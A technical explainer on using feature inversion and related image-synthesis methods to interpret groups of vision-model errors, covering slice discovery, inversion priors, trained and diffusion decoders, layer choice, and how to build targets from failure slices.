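# Feature inversion for explaining groups of vision-model errors: what the synthesised images can and cannot show

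## Failure slices and what an explanation of one has to supply

Feature inversion makes an image whose internal representation in a neural network matches a chosen target. Computer vision researchers developed it to study what information networks keep from images. It may also help with debugging. When a vision model keeps failing on images that have something in common, an engineer can average the model's representations of those images, synthesise an image that matches the average, and look in it for clues to what the model responds to in them. The usefulness of the synthesised image depends on what the engineer does not yet know about the failure.

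Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes an audit of how well a popular image classifier, a ResNet18 network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, can tell whether a photograph shows a car. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) displays the 155 photographs that the network got wrong. Several seem to be mislabelled pictures of cars, and a person scrolling through the rest would struggle to spot a pattern. An automatic search found two candidate groups, photographs taken from inside a car and photographs of racing cars. The Stanford post presents both as hypotheses, gives no error rate for either, and notes that their importance depends on the user. A company building self-driving cars may not care that a model misses car interiors, while a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a lot about errors on racing cars.

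An overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal either group. If interiors make up 1% of the photographs, a network that gets every one of them wrong loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a gap in a network that sorts portraits by hair colour. The network reached 95.7% accuracy on average but 35.6% on the worst of four groups formed by hair colour and gender. The paper identifies blond men, who account for about 1% of the portraits, as the failure.

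The hidden group can also be the one that matters most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Treated patients dominated the overall score because 80% of the positive cases had a drain, but the untreated patients are the ones whose lives are in danger.

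A *slice* is a subset of a dataset whose members share some property, such as "X-rays of a collapsed lung without a drain". A *failure slice*, which many papers call an "error slice", is a slice on which the model's error rate is well above its overall error rate. Jiang and colleagues write this condition as e(s) ≫ e(D), where e is the error rate, s the slice and D the whole dataset. The size of the gap required is a matter of convention. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), for instance, required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy between the slice and the remaining data. The 155 mistakes on cars have an error rate of 100% but do not form a slice, because they share nothing except that the network got them wrong. "Photographs taken inside cars" is a slice, and it includes the interiors that the network classified correctly.

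### Feature vectors, layers and encoders

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 of them. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the last layer outputs one score per class. The list a layer computes for an image is the image's *feature vector* at that layer, also called its representation or embedding.

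One image therefore has as many feature vectors as the network has layers, each holding different information. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) treated each layer of several networks as a separate representation. They found that several layers retain photographically accurate information, and that the networks become more invariant with depth, as differences that don't matter for the task, such as viewpoint or lighting, gradually drop out of the vector. So two photographs can have nearly the same feature vector in a later layer even when their pixels differ. The distance between two vectors roughly measures how similar the images are in the information that layer retains.

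An *encoder* is a network, or part of one, that turns an image into a feature vector. It may be the early and middle layers of the model whose errors are under study, or a separate network. CLIP is a common choice for the latter, trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. Two encoders can differ in which images they give similar vectors, and an image synthesised from a feature vector reflects the encoder that produced the vector.

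### How slice discovery finds a group

If someone has already labelled each image for the relevant property, finding a failure slice only requires counting. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) notes that practitioners in many domains lack such labels. *Slice discovery* is the automatic search for failure slices without these labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to compute a feature vector for every image, often reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions, cluster them, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on each.

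Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, has three steps. It first runs the images of a validation set (labelled images held back from training) through CLIP or a similar encoder. It then fits a mixture model, a statistical description of the data as several overlapping groups. Each group has its own region of feature space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximise

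$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where z is an image's feature vector, y its true label, ŷ the model's prediction and S_j membership of group j. The exponent γ sets how much the errors count. At zero, the formula groups images by their feature vectors alone. As γ rises, a group increasingly has to consist of images that the model treats in the same way, for example cars that it calls "not a car".

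In the third step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the feature vectors in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, since otherwise the best description of every group of cars would be "car". It then compares the result with the vectors of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase. This comparison is possible because CLIP places texts and images in the same space.

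To measure how often Domino succeeds, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a classifier they had made to fail on a known slice. Domino recovered the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applied Domino to a classifier's results on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The worst group had an error rate of 62%, against 1.5% in the data outside the five groups shown. It held about 6% of the portraits and, by the published figures, roughly 64% of all the errors, so Domino had found a real concentration of failures. But its descriptions of the group included "a photo of the vocalist person" and "a photo of the choreographer person", which are of little use to an engineer deciding what to fix. Another of the five groups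 had an error rate slightly below the overall one, so it was not a failure slice.

Later work has criticised the clustering itself. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes the poor coherence of many clustered slices to feature vectors that mix several properties, and describes a move towards tagging images with attributes before grouping them. *GH-ESD* (2025) accepts clustering for classifying whole images but finds it insufficient for detecting or outlining objects, where failures often depend on how things in the image relate to one another.

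### Three questions about a slice

Once a search has returned a group of images, someone has to turn it into an *error hypothesis*, a statement in words of the kind of image on which the model is supposed to fail. *VISLIX* (2025) calls this step essential and demanding. An explanation meant to help with it may answer any of three questions:

- What do the images in the slice have in common?
- What does the network register in them?
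- What causes the errors?

A network registers a property, in the sense meant here, if its feature vectors carry information about whether the property is present.

Knowing what the images in a failure slice share is not enough to identify why the model fails on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues sort failure slices by cause: the kind of image may be rare in the training data, its labels may often be wrong, or the model may rely on a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, as the drain goes with the collapsed lung. "Photographs taken inside cars" could have any of these causes, and the images might look much the same in each case. Each cause needs a different repair, so collecting more photographs of car interiors does little good if the problem is wrong labels.

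A shared property can also suggest the wrong cause, as patients' sex did for chest X-ray classifiers. Earlier studies had found that these classifiers perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues ran slice discovery on two public X-ray collections and found chest drains unevenly spread between the best and worst slices. In one collection, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had a drain, against 14.7% of the women. The performance difference between the sexes was statistically significant on an ordinary test set from that collection (p < 0.001), but not on one where drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the slices also differed in the patients' other diseases, which the team did not investigate. Still, drains are a much better candidate for the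 cause than sex. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found better performance on cases with drains (AUC 0.85, against 0.77 without), but its difference between the sexes was in the opposite direction to that in two earlier studies.

The information in a network's feature vectors may also fail to explain its errors. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that answer written questions about X-rays. Two of the models answered "no" for all 432 images that showed a pneumothorax. Yet when the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal feature vectors, it could recover the condition. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weak representation and partly to later processing that suppresses the finding. An engineer who knew only that the vectors carried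 information about pneumothorax might well conclude that the models could detect it.

The gap between what images share and what the network registers depends largely on the encoder. Domino uses CLIP to group and describe images, so its phrases concern what CLIP registers. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that explanations from an outside language model are disconnected from the reasoning of the model under study and may mislead. But the outside encoder is often better at finding the slice. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on natural images, the share of each group's top ten images that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's own feature vectors. This advantage was much smaller where the classifier relied on a spurious feature, presumably because the classifier then has to register that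 feature itself. An engineer can reasonably use one encoder to find a group and another to study it, provided they name both when reporting the result.

Papers blur these questions when they call a slice "coherent". Eyuboglu and colleagues call a slice coherent if a human-understandable concept unites it. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead require the errors to be "wrong for the same reason", and they estimate the reason from how the loss on each test image would change if a given training image were removed. Their example is a hip-fracture model that picks up the frequency signature of one hospital's scanner. Errors caused by such a signature would be coherent in their sense, but a person looking at the X-rays might see nothing in common.

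### The explanations on offer

The simplest explanation is a set of *exemplars*, real images from the slice. They give evidence of what the images share, but Stanford AI Lab warns that people may miss the common element even in a coherent slice, and users in later tests did misdescribe slices. An *attribution map* is a heat map of the image regions that most affected a prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that practitioners commonly combine such maps with manual inspection, a practice they call slow and prone to confirmation bias. A *text description*, like Domino's phrases, comes closest to a ready-made error hypothesis, but it depends on the model that supplied the words. A *synthesised image* is a new picture that an algorithm computes from the network, and it gives the most direct evidence of what the network responds to.

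Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the two main ways to synthesise an image from a network. *Feature inversion* produces an image whose feature vector is close to a given target vector. They took the 1,000 numbers that the last layer of a network called VGG-M computes for one photograph, and produced four different images to match them by adjusting the pixels of random noise. The differences between the four images show what that layer's output does not capture. *Activation maximisation*, which many papers call feature visualisation, produces an image that makes one unit or direction in the network respond as strongly as possible. In AlexNet, another classifier, they computed an image to excite the unit that scores images for the class "tree frog", without using a photograph as a target.

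Feature inversion can start from a failure slice's own images by using their average feature vector as the target, and it penalises responses that overshoot this target as well as those that fall short. Activation maximisation requires someone to choose a unit or direction first and rewards any increase in the response, so the image can exaggerate a pattern well beyond anything in the slice. Most experiments on whether people can interpret synthesised images have used activation maximisation.

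## How an image is synthesised from a feature vector

Feature inversion treats the picture as the unknown in an optimisation problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, gave the problem the form that later papers treat as standard. Write Φ(x) for the feature vector that an encoder computes for an image x at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ for the target vector. The method looks for the image

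$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the image's feature vector and the target. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much a natural look matters relative to a close match. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the image's pixels change.

The penalty is the simplest kind of *image prior*, meaning any rule, constraint or trained generator that pushes the synthesised image towards looking natural. To interpret the image, readers need to know which prior was used, because part of the image comes from the prior rather than from the network under study.

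### The optimisation loop

Mahendran and Vedaldi solve the problem by gradient descent:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the encoder as far as the chosen layer and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is how much the objective would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, works backwards through the layers and delivers all these numbers in one pass.
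4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the objective no longer falls.

Mahendran and Vedaldi keep the step size constant for a few hundred rounds, then cut it tenfold. Each step also carries over 0.9 of the previous one, which speeds up the optimisation where successive gradients agree. The loop requires the encoder's weights, because the gradient has to pass through every layer, but no training images or second network. If a dog's face emerges from the noise, it can't have come from a stored photograph or a generator trained to produce dogs.

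Recent methods keep the same loop but change the details. *Hypersolid* (2026) starts with a canvas of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it to 224 by 224, running 4,000 steps at each of five sizes, so the broad layout forms before the canvas is large enough for fine detail. It also replaces the squared distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. An image can therefore match the target even if the network's responses to it are all weaker or stronger than the target values by the same factor.

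### Total variation

The main penalty in Mahendran and Vedaldi's method is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

With β = 1, a row of four pixels with values (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3, while a row with a single edge (0, 0, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore suppresses speckle but allows flat patches with clean borders. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 also scores 1, because the penalty depends on the overall change, not how abrupt it is. In networks that skip pixels as they shrink the image, using β = 1 left bright spikes at the sampled points. Setting β = 2 removes the spikes, because a sharp edge still scores 1 but a ramp of three equal steps scores only a third. The optimiser then spreads every change over several pixels,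 and the picture looks washed out.

Mahendran and Vedaldi add a second, weaker rule that keeps pixel values within a normal range. Neither rule contains information about what objects look like, so together they can make an image smooth but can't add features such as a beak or a wheel.

### Many images fit one target

Suppose an encoder computed only two numbers, the average brightness of the left and right halves of the image, and the target were 0.8 and 0.2. A photograph of a window beside a dark wall might match the target exactly, and so might a suitable pattern of random dots. With total variation as the penalty and β = 1, the loop would tend towards two flat patches, one light and one dark, because the target sets the brightness of each half and the penalty favours flatness.

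The late layers of real encoders output more than two numbers, but still far fewer than there are pixels. *Readout Representation* (2025) therefore defines the result of an inversion as the set of all images whose features are as close to the target as possible. The four images that Mahendran and Vedaldi made from one photograph's last-layer output all belong to such a set. When they inverted the late-layer features of a flamingo photograph in a close copy of AlexNet, the resulting images showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

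*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) makes the same point about the method as a whole: the target determines a set of possible images, and the starting noise, the penalty and the optimisation path determine which one is produced. In Shu's demonstration, three runs from different noise matched the target about equally well but only weakly resembled the photograph it came from. Shu's alternative avoids the search by tracing the features back through the activations that one particular photograph produced. It doesn't directly apply to a feature vector averaged over many photographs, because no single photograph produced that average.

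Weakening the prior's penalty lets the image match the target feature vector more closely but makes it look less natural. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the mismatch as a percentage of the typical distance between two test images in feature space. At the last layer, it averaged 5.3% with the weakest penalty they tried and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger. They still chose the strong penalty for the late layers, partly by eye, because it gave pictures that people could interpret. With a much lower penalty, the inversions remained very accurate but barely resembled natural images.

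A synthesised image may match its target feature vector partly through patterns that no viewer could notice, because invisible changes to an image can move its vector a long way. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) describes an experiment that adjusted the pixels of AI-generated paintings to push their CLIP feature vectors along one direction. The technique is closer to activation maximisation than to inversion, because the objective had no target vector. In the four paintings for which the paper gives figures, no pixel changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results looked almost identical to the originals. Yet in a two-dimensional projection of CLIP's feature space, the paintings moved by between 0.21 and 0.47. By comparison, the two furthest apart had started 0.54 from each other.

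### Random shifts and the Fourier form

Researchers developed the next two priors mainly for activation maximisation. Both also work for inversion, because they change how the loop handles the image and leave the objective unchanged. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) reviews them.

The first prior shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each forward pass. A pattern that matches the target feature vector only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops matching when the image moves, so the optimisation loop favours patterns that still match after these changes. This prior needs only the encoder's weights. It also suppresses fine detail that depends on exact position, whether or not the network uses it.

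The second prior has the loop adjust an image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. The transform represents the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to stripes one pixel wide. Each wave has a *magnitude*, its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests fall. In the form that Fel and colleagues credit to Olah and colleagues, a scaling factor also boosts the broad waves. Fine stripes can still appear if the gradient updates keep strengthening them. A total variation penalty or a blur is less selective, because it also removes edges that the network responds to.

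The approach works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier form to maximise the class scores of a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The resulting pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than natural photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in pictures from older networks such as VGG. They report that people cannot interpret the transformer's pictures and that adding more random transformations does not help.

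### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO (short for magnitude constrained optimisation), replaces the boost with a hard constraint. They average the Fourier magnitudes of a large collection of natural photographs, such as ImageNet, and give every synthesised image exactly those magnitudes. The loop can change only the phases. If r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases and 𝓕⁻¹ for the transform that turns waves back into pixels, the image is

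$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

Each round builds the image from the current phases, adds a little random noise, cuts out a random crop averaging about a quarter of the picture, enlarges it, and runs it through the network. The gradient then passes back through the transform to the phases. Fel and colleagues run 256 rounds. They chose to optimise the phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. A photograph rebuilt with its own phases and another photograph's magnitudes should therefore still be recognisable.

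MACO needs the encoder's weights and a set of natural images, though the averaging is needed only once. It has half as many numbers to adjust as the ordinary Fourier form and no penalty weight to tune. The natural images alone determine the balance between coarse and fine structure, while the optimisation positions the edges and shapes. Some regions may contain something that looks like an object even though they hardly affect the match. Fel and colleagues therefore average the pixel gradients over the whole run and use the result as a mask to fade out regions the optimisation hardly touched.

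The evidence on MACO is mostly about activation maximisation. Fel and colleagues also use it for inversion, matching the features of several photographs at the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer, but they show only the resulting images. Their numerical scores and their study with people concern images that maximise a class score. One of those results probably applies to inversion too. On a transformer called FlexiViT, images made with both the noise and the crops reached an average class score of 5.05. With neither, the score rose to 11.7 and the images were further from natural ones. The more natural images therefore had less than half the class score, just as Mahendran and Vedaldi's strong penalty made their images match the feature vector less closely.

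The constraint may also keep some spurious features from showing in the synthesised image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs, particularly when the feature is spurious. A scanner's frequency signature, as in Wang and colleagues' hip-fracture example, would probably appear largely in the magnitudes, which MACO keeps fixed.

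### Trained decoders

A different approach is to learn the inverse. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to take a feature vector and output the image it came from. For training, they ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, recorded the feature vectors, and adjusted the decoder f to minimise the squared error between its output and the original pixels:

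$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\Phi(x)) \rVert^2$$

This error is a distance between images, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise a distance between feature vectors. The decoder's expected error is lowest when it outputs the average of all natural images that could have produced the vector, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if a vector fits two photographs equally well, a certain pixel may be black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. A decoder that outputs black for that pixel has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that outputs mid-grey (0.5) has an average squared error of 0.25. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards grey at that pixel, and towards the average at every other pixel where the candidates differ.

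The decoded image is sharp where the feature vector, combined with what the decoder learned from photographs, determines what was there, and blurred where several possibilities remain. Images from the optimisation loop don't show this difference, because the loop settles on one candidate and renders the uncertain parts as definitely as the rest.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer, which took between 15 and 60 passes through the ImageNet training set. On the hardware of the time, a trained decoder inverted a feature vector in about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the optimisation loop. A decoder needs the encoder's outputs but not its gradients, so an engineer could use one with a model whose weights are unavailable.

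The drawback of a trained decoder is that it imposes a much stronger prior on the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptors such as HOG, which records the direction of edges. They computed these descriptors from greyscale images, so the descriptors held no colour information, but the decoders still produced colour pictures. Grass, sky and sea usually came out right, while people sometimes stayed grey and objects occasionally came out in the wrong colour. All of these colours came from the training photographs. The decoders for AlexNet's upper layers even produced somewhat realistic pictures from random feature vectors that were not computed from any photograph.

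The follow-up paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), attributes the over-smoothing to this averaging and adds further terms to the training error. One is an adversarial loss, which is lower when a second network, trained to distinguish the decoder's outputs from real photographs, mistakes them for photographs. Mid-grey no longer minimises the error, since real photographs seldom look like averages, and the decoder has to produce one specific version. The picture is sharper, but a sharp region no longer indicates that the feature vector determined its content. More generally, as Shu notes, a decoder's output depends jointly on the target and on the decoder's architecture and training data.

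### Diffusion models conditioned on feature maps

If many images fit one feature vector, a method can also return several of them. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) was an early attempt to learn a distribution of images for each feature vector instead of a single best guess. More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a photograph by removing a little at a time.

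*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images from a classifier's *feature map*, the grid of vectors that the network computes before it averages over positions. For ResNet50, the last such grid is 7 by 7, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. The method leaves a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and adds a trainable copy of some of its parts, which receives the feature map and feeds corrections into the original. During training, the combined system receives a noisy photograph and the photograph's feature map, and learns to predict the noise. To invert a feature map, it starts from random noise and takes 50 denoising steps. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same feature map.

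Comparing several samples helps to separate what comes from the target from what the generator adds. Features that appear in every sample may come from the target, but the generator may also add them regularly. Neukirch and colleagues use a more controlled comparison to find out what a part of a feature map represents. They weaken that part, generate one image from the original map and one from the altered map with the same starting noise, and compare the two. They repeat this with five different noise samples and take the median difference. Since the noise and the generator are the same within each pair, the difference must come from the change to the feature map.

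Training took 45 to 60 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and every new network or layer needs its own training run. Generating 10,000 images took about 12 hours on one card, roughly four seconds each. Besides the feature maps, the method needs a large set of training images and a diffusion model that can already generate the relevant kind of image. Neukirch and colleagues tested only natural images and artworks and left medical imaging to future work, so an engineer working with the chest X-rays from the previous section might have no suitable diffusion model to start from.

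They checked ten reconstructions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet50 is an older convolutional network, ConvNeXt a newer one, and SwinV2 a vision transformer. Cosine similarity compares the reconstruction's feature map with the original's, cell by cell, and is 1 when their directions match exactly. The next two columns give the share of reconstructions for which the network's top prediction, or one of its top five, matched the class it gave the original photograph. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, and lower values mean they are closer.

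| Network and target | Cosine similarity | Same class, first choice | Same class, first five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt, full map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2, full map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.56 |
| ResNet50, averaged over positions | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over positions | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.01 |
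| SwinV2, averaged over positions | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.21 |

The cosine similarity for the two newer networks is about 0.6. Neukirch and colleagues call this alignment very good, but it leaves a good deal unmatched, and nothing in the sampling procedure corrects the mismatch. Unlike the optimisation loop, which measures the mismatch at every step, FeatInv takes the target as an input and never checks whether the finished image reproduces it. A user should therefore run the image back through the encoder and report the similarity.

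A matching class is weak evidence that a synthesised image conveys more about the target than a one-word label would. Neukirch and colleagues also had the diffusion model generate images from class names alone, and classifiers ranked the intended class first for 65% to 72% of them. ResNet50's 63% is below that range, though the comparison isn't exact because the range is for matches with the intended class, not with an original photograph's class.

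They also tested each network on images made from the other networks' features, and found that the images transferred well. ResNet50 assigned the original class to 77% of the images made from SwinV2's features, but only to 63% of those made from its own. They take this as a sign of robustness. The result also means that the score depends heavily on how closely a picture resembles the original photograph, and is a poor measure of whether the picture is specific to the network under study.

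With averaged maps as targets, the generator recovers the class in only 22% of cases. ResNet50 computes its class scores from the averaged vector, so the vector contains everything the prediction depends on, and the poor results come from the generator's failure to use that information. With these targets, the diffusion model also depends heavily on its text prompt, a stock phrase asking for a high-quality, professional image, and can't produce natural-looking pictures without strong guidance from the prompt.

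Inversion also works less well when the target does not come from a single photograph. When Neukirch and colleagues blended the feature maps of two photographs, the match was usually worst for an equal blend. They took this as a sign that such an average is not in general well defined. Some blends did combine the object from one picture with the background from the other. The average of a whole slice blends many more maps, and FeatInv cannot detect when a target is outside the range it can handle, so it would still return a convincing photograph.

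### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer determines what information the target contains, and so what any prior has to supply. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all twenty stages of their copy of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the first few stages were almost identical to the original photograph. Those from the convolutional layers, roughly the first two thirds of the network, still resembled the photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the last layers contained parts similar but not identical to the ones in the photograph, often in different places. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes a similar trend in vision transformers. In its examples of nearest-neighbour searches in ImageNet, searches with early features found images with similar colours and textures, while searches with late features more often found images of the same class.

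An image can have a low inversion error without resembling the original. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's tests, the last layer had one of the lowest errors because its 1,000 numbers are easy to match, but the images synthesised from it looked least like the original.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, however, recovered colours and the rough position of objects from every layer of AlexNet, including the last, where the optimisation loop had lost both. The photographic prior can't explain all of this. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, the decoder reproduced the altered colour from the last layer's output. Few training photographs can have contained blue apples, so the colour must have been in the vector. Most of the recoverable information was in the small scores of classes that the network had not chosen, since setting the five largest scores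 to zero did little harm to the reconstructions.

The two methods produce different images from the same vector because they differ in how they treat faint traces of information. A decoder learns to use any trace that helps it predict pixels. In the optimisation loop, a faint trace hardly changes the distance to the target, and the smoothness penalty can easily outweigh it. So if an optimised image shows an object in the wrong place or colour, the vector may still record the correct place or colour. Even if a decoder recovers that information, this doesn't show that the network uses it.

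Newer architectures also seem to keep more detail late in the network. FeatInv's reconstructions from the last feature maps of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely matched the originals in colour and fine detail, whereas those from ResNet50 often matched only in content and layout. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the feature spaces. The networks also take inputs of different sizes, from 224 to 384 pixels a side, which may explain part of it.

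The sensible layer to invert for a failure slice depends on the suspected cause. If the images may share a texture, a border or a mark in one corner, an early or middle layer is more likely to show it. A late layer suits a shared kind of object or scene, as long as no one draws conclusions from where things appear in the synthesised image. The table lists the settings that most affect how the image looks.

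| Setting | Visible effect | Evidence and technique |
|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothness penalty | Close match, but the picture hardly looks natural | Mahendran and Vedaldi, inversion |
| Strong smoothness penalty | Readable shapes, soft edges, somewhat poorer match | Mahendran and Vedaldi, inversion |
| Total variation exponent β | Bright spikes at 1, washed-out edges at 2 | Mahendran and Vedaldi, inversion |
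| Different starting noise | Objects move, multiply or change size | Mahendran and Vedaldi, inversion |
| Random crops and added noise | More natural picture, weaker response | Fel and colleagues, activation maximisation |
| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | Natural balance of coarse and fine structure, even where the network responds to something else | Fel and colleagues, mostly activation maximisation |
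| Squared-error decoder | Blur where the target leaves several possibilities open, typical colours filled in | Dosovitskiy and Brox, inversion |
| Diffusion model, full feature map | Sharp photograph, with invented detail wherever the target is silent | Neukirch and colleagues, inversion |
| Diffusion model, averaged map | General setting of the original at best, often the wrong object | Neukirch and colleagues, inversion |
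| Stronger text guidance | Garish colours and distorted shapes with a full map, more convincing objects with an averaged one | Neukirch and colleagues, inversion |
| Early layer | Near-copy of the original photograph | Mahendran and Vedaldi, inversion |
| Late layer | Recognisable parts in the wrong places with the optimisation loop, blurred but roughly in place with a decoder | Mahendran and Vedaldi; Dosovitskiy and Brox, inversion |

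## Turning a group of errors into a target

Feature inversion takes one target, but a failure slice contains many images, each with its own feature vector. The engineer therefore has to reduce the group to one or a few vectors before starting the optimisation. They can average the vectors, pick one real image, split the group, subtract the features of images the model gets right, or break the vectors down into parts. These choices can produce completely different pictures, even with the same encoder, layer and prior.

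### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gets 100 photographs of dogs wrong, and an encoder describes each photograph with two numbers, the first for grass and the second for a wire fence. Sixty of the errors show dogs on grass and lie at (4, 0). The other forty show dogs behind a fence and lie at (0, 4). Of the 1,000 dog photographs the classifier gets right, 600 show dogs on grass, 50 show dogs behind a fence, and 350 show neither grass nor a fence and lie at (0, 0). The average of these 1,000 photographs is (2.4, 0.2).

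| Target | Value | What a perfect synthesis would show |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the errors | (2.4, 1.6) | Some grass and some fence in the same picture |
| Vector of the most central error | (4, 0) | Grass |
| One mean per sub-cluster | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | Grass in one picture, a fence in the other |
| Mean of the errors minus mean of the correct images | (0, 1.4) | A fence |
| Concept directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Grass in one picture, a fence in the other |

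### The mean

The mean is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the members of the group, so it summarises them well if they lie close together. But the mean here is 2.3 from the grass photographs and 3.4 from the fence photographs, and its inversion doesn't depict any image in the slice. A hundred photographs of dogs on thin grass behind a faint fence, all at (2.4, 1.6), would have the same mean. An engineer looking at the inversion therefore can't tell whether all the errors share a property weakly or some of them have it strongly.

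Averaging also shortens the vector. The mean has a length of 2.9, whereas each error's vector has a length of 4. Minimising squared distance to the mean therefore favours an image that produces a weaker response than any of the photographs did, while cosine distance constrains only the relative sizes of the vector's components.

The closest precedent for mean targets is the activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and took the feature vector at one random position in each. They laid the vectors out in two dimensions with similar ones close together, divided the layout into a grid, and synthesised an image from the mean vector of each cell. Many of the images are recognisable as fur, animal heads, water or text. The averaging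 probably works because each cell holds similar vectors, and each vector describes one patch of a photograph rather than the whole scene. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong cell size can hide important features in the averages.

They call the technique feature inversion, but their objective is partly activation maximisation. If v is the averaged vector and h the synthesised image's vector, they maximise

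$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product of the two vectors multiplied by the nth power of their cosine similarity. The cosine keeps the image close to the target's direction, while the dot product rewards a stronger response without limit.

The atlas also led to some error hypotheses that held up when tested. When Carter and colleagues compared the images linked to "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark images resembled the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network's answer switched to the intended class for about two in five photographs. Some comparisons between classes revealed no such patch, and the researchers chose which patches to test.

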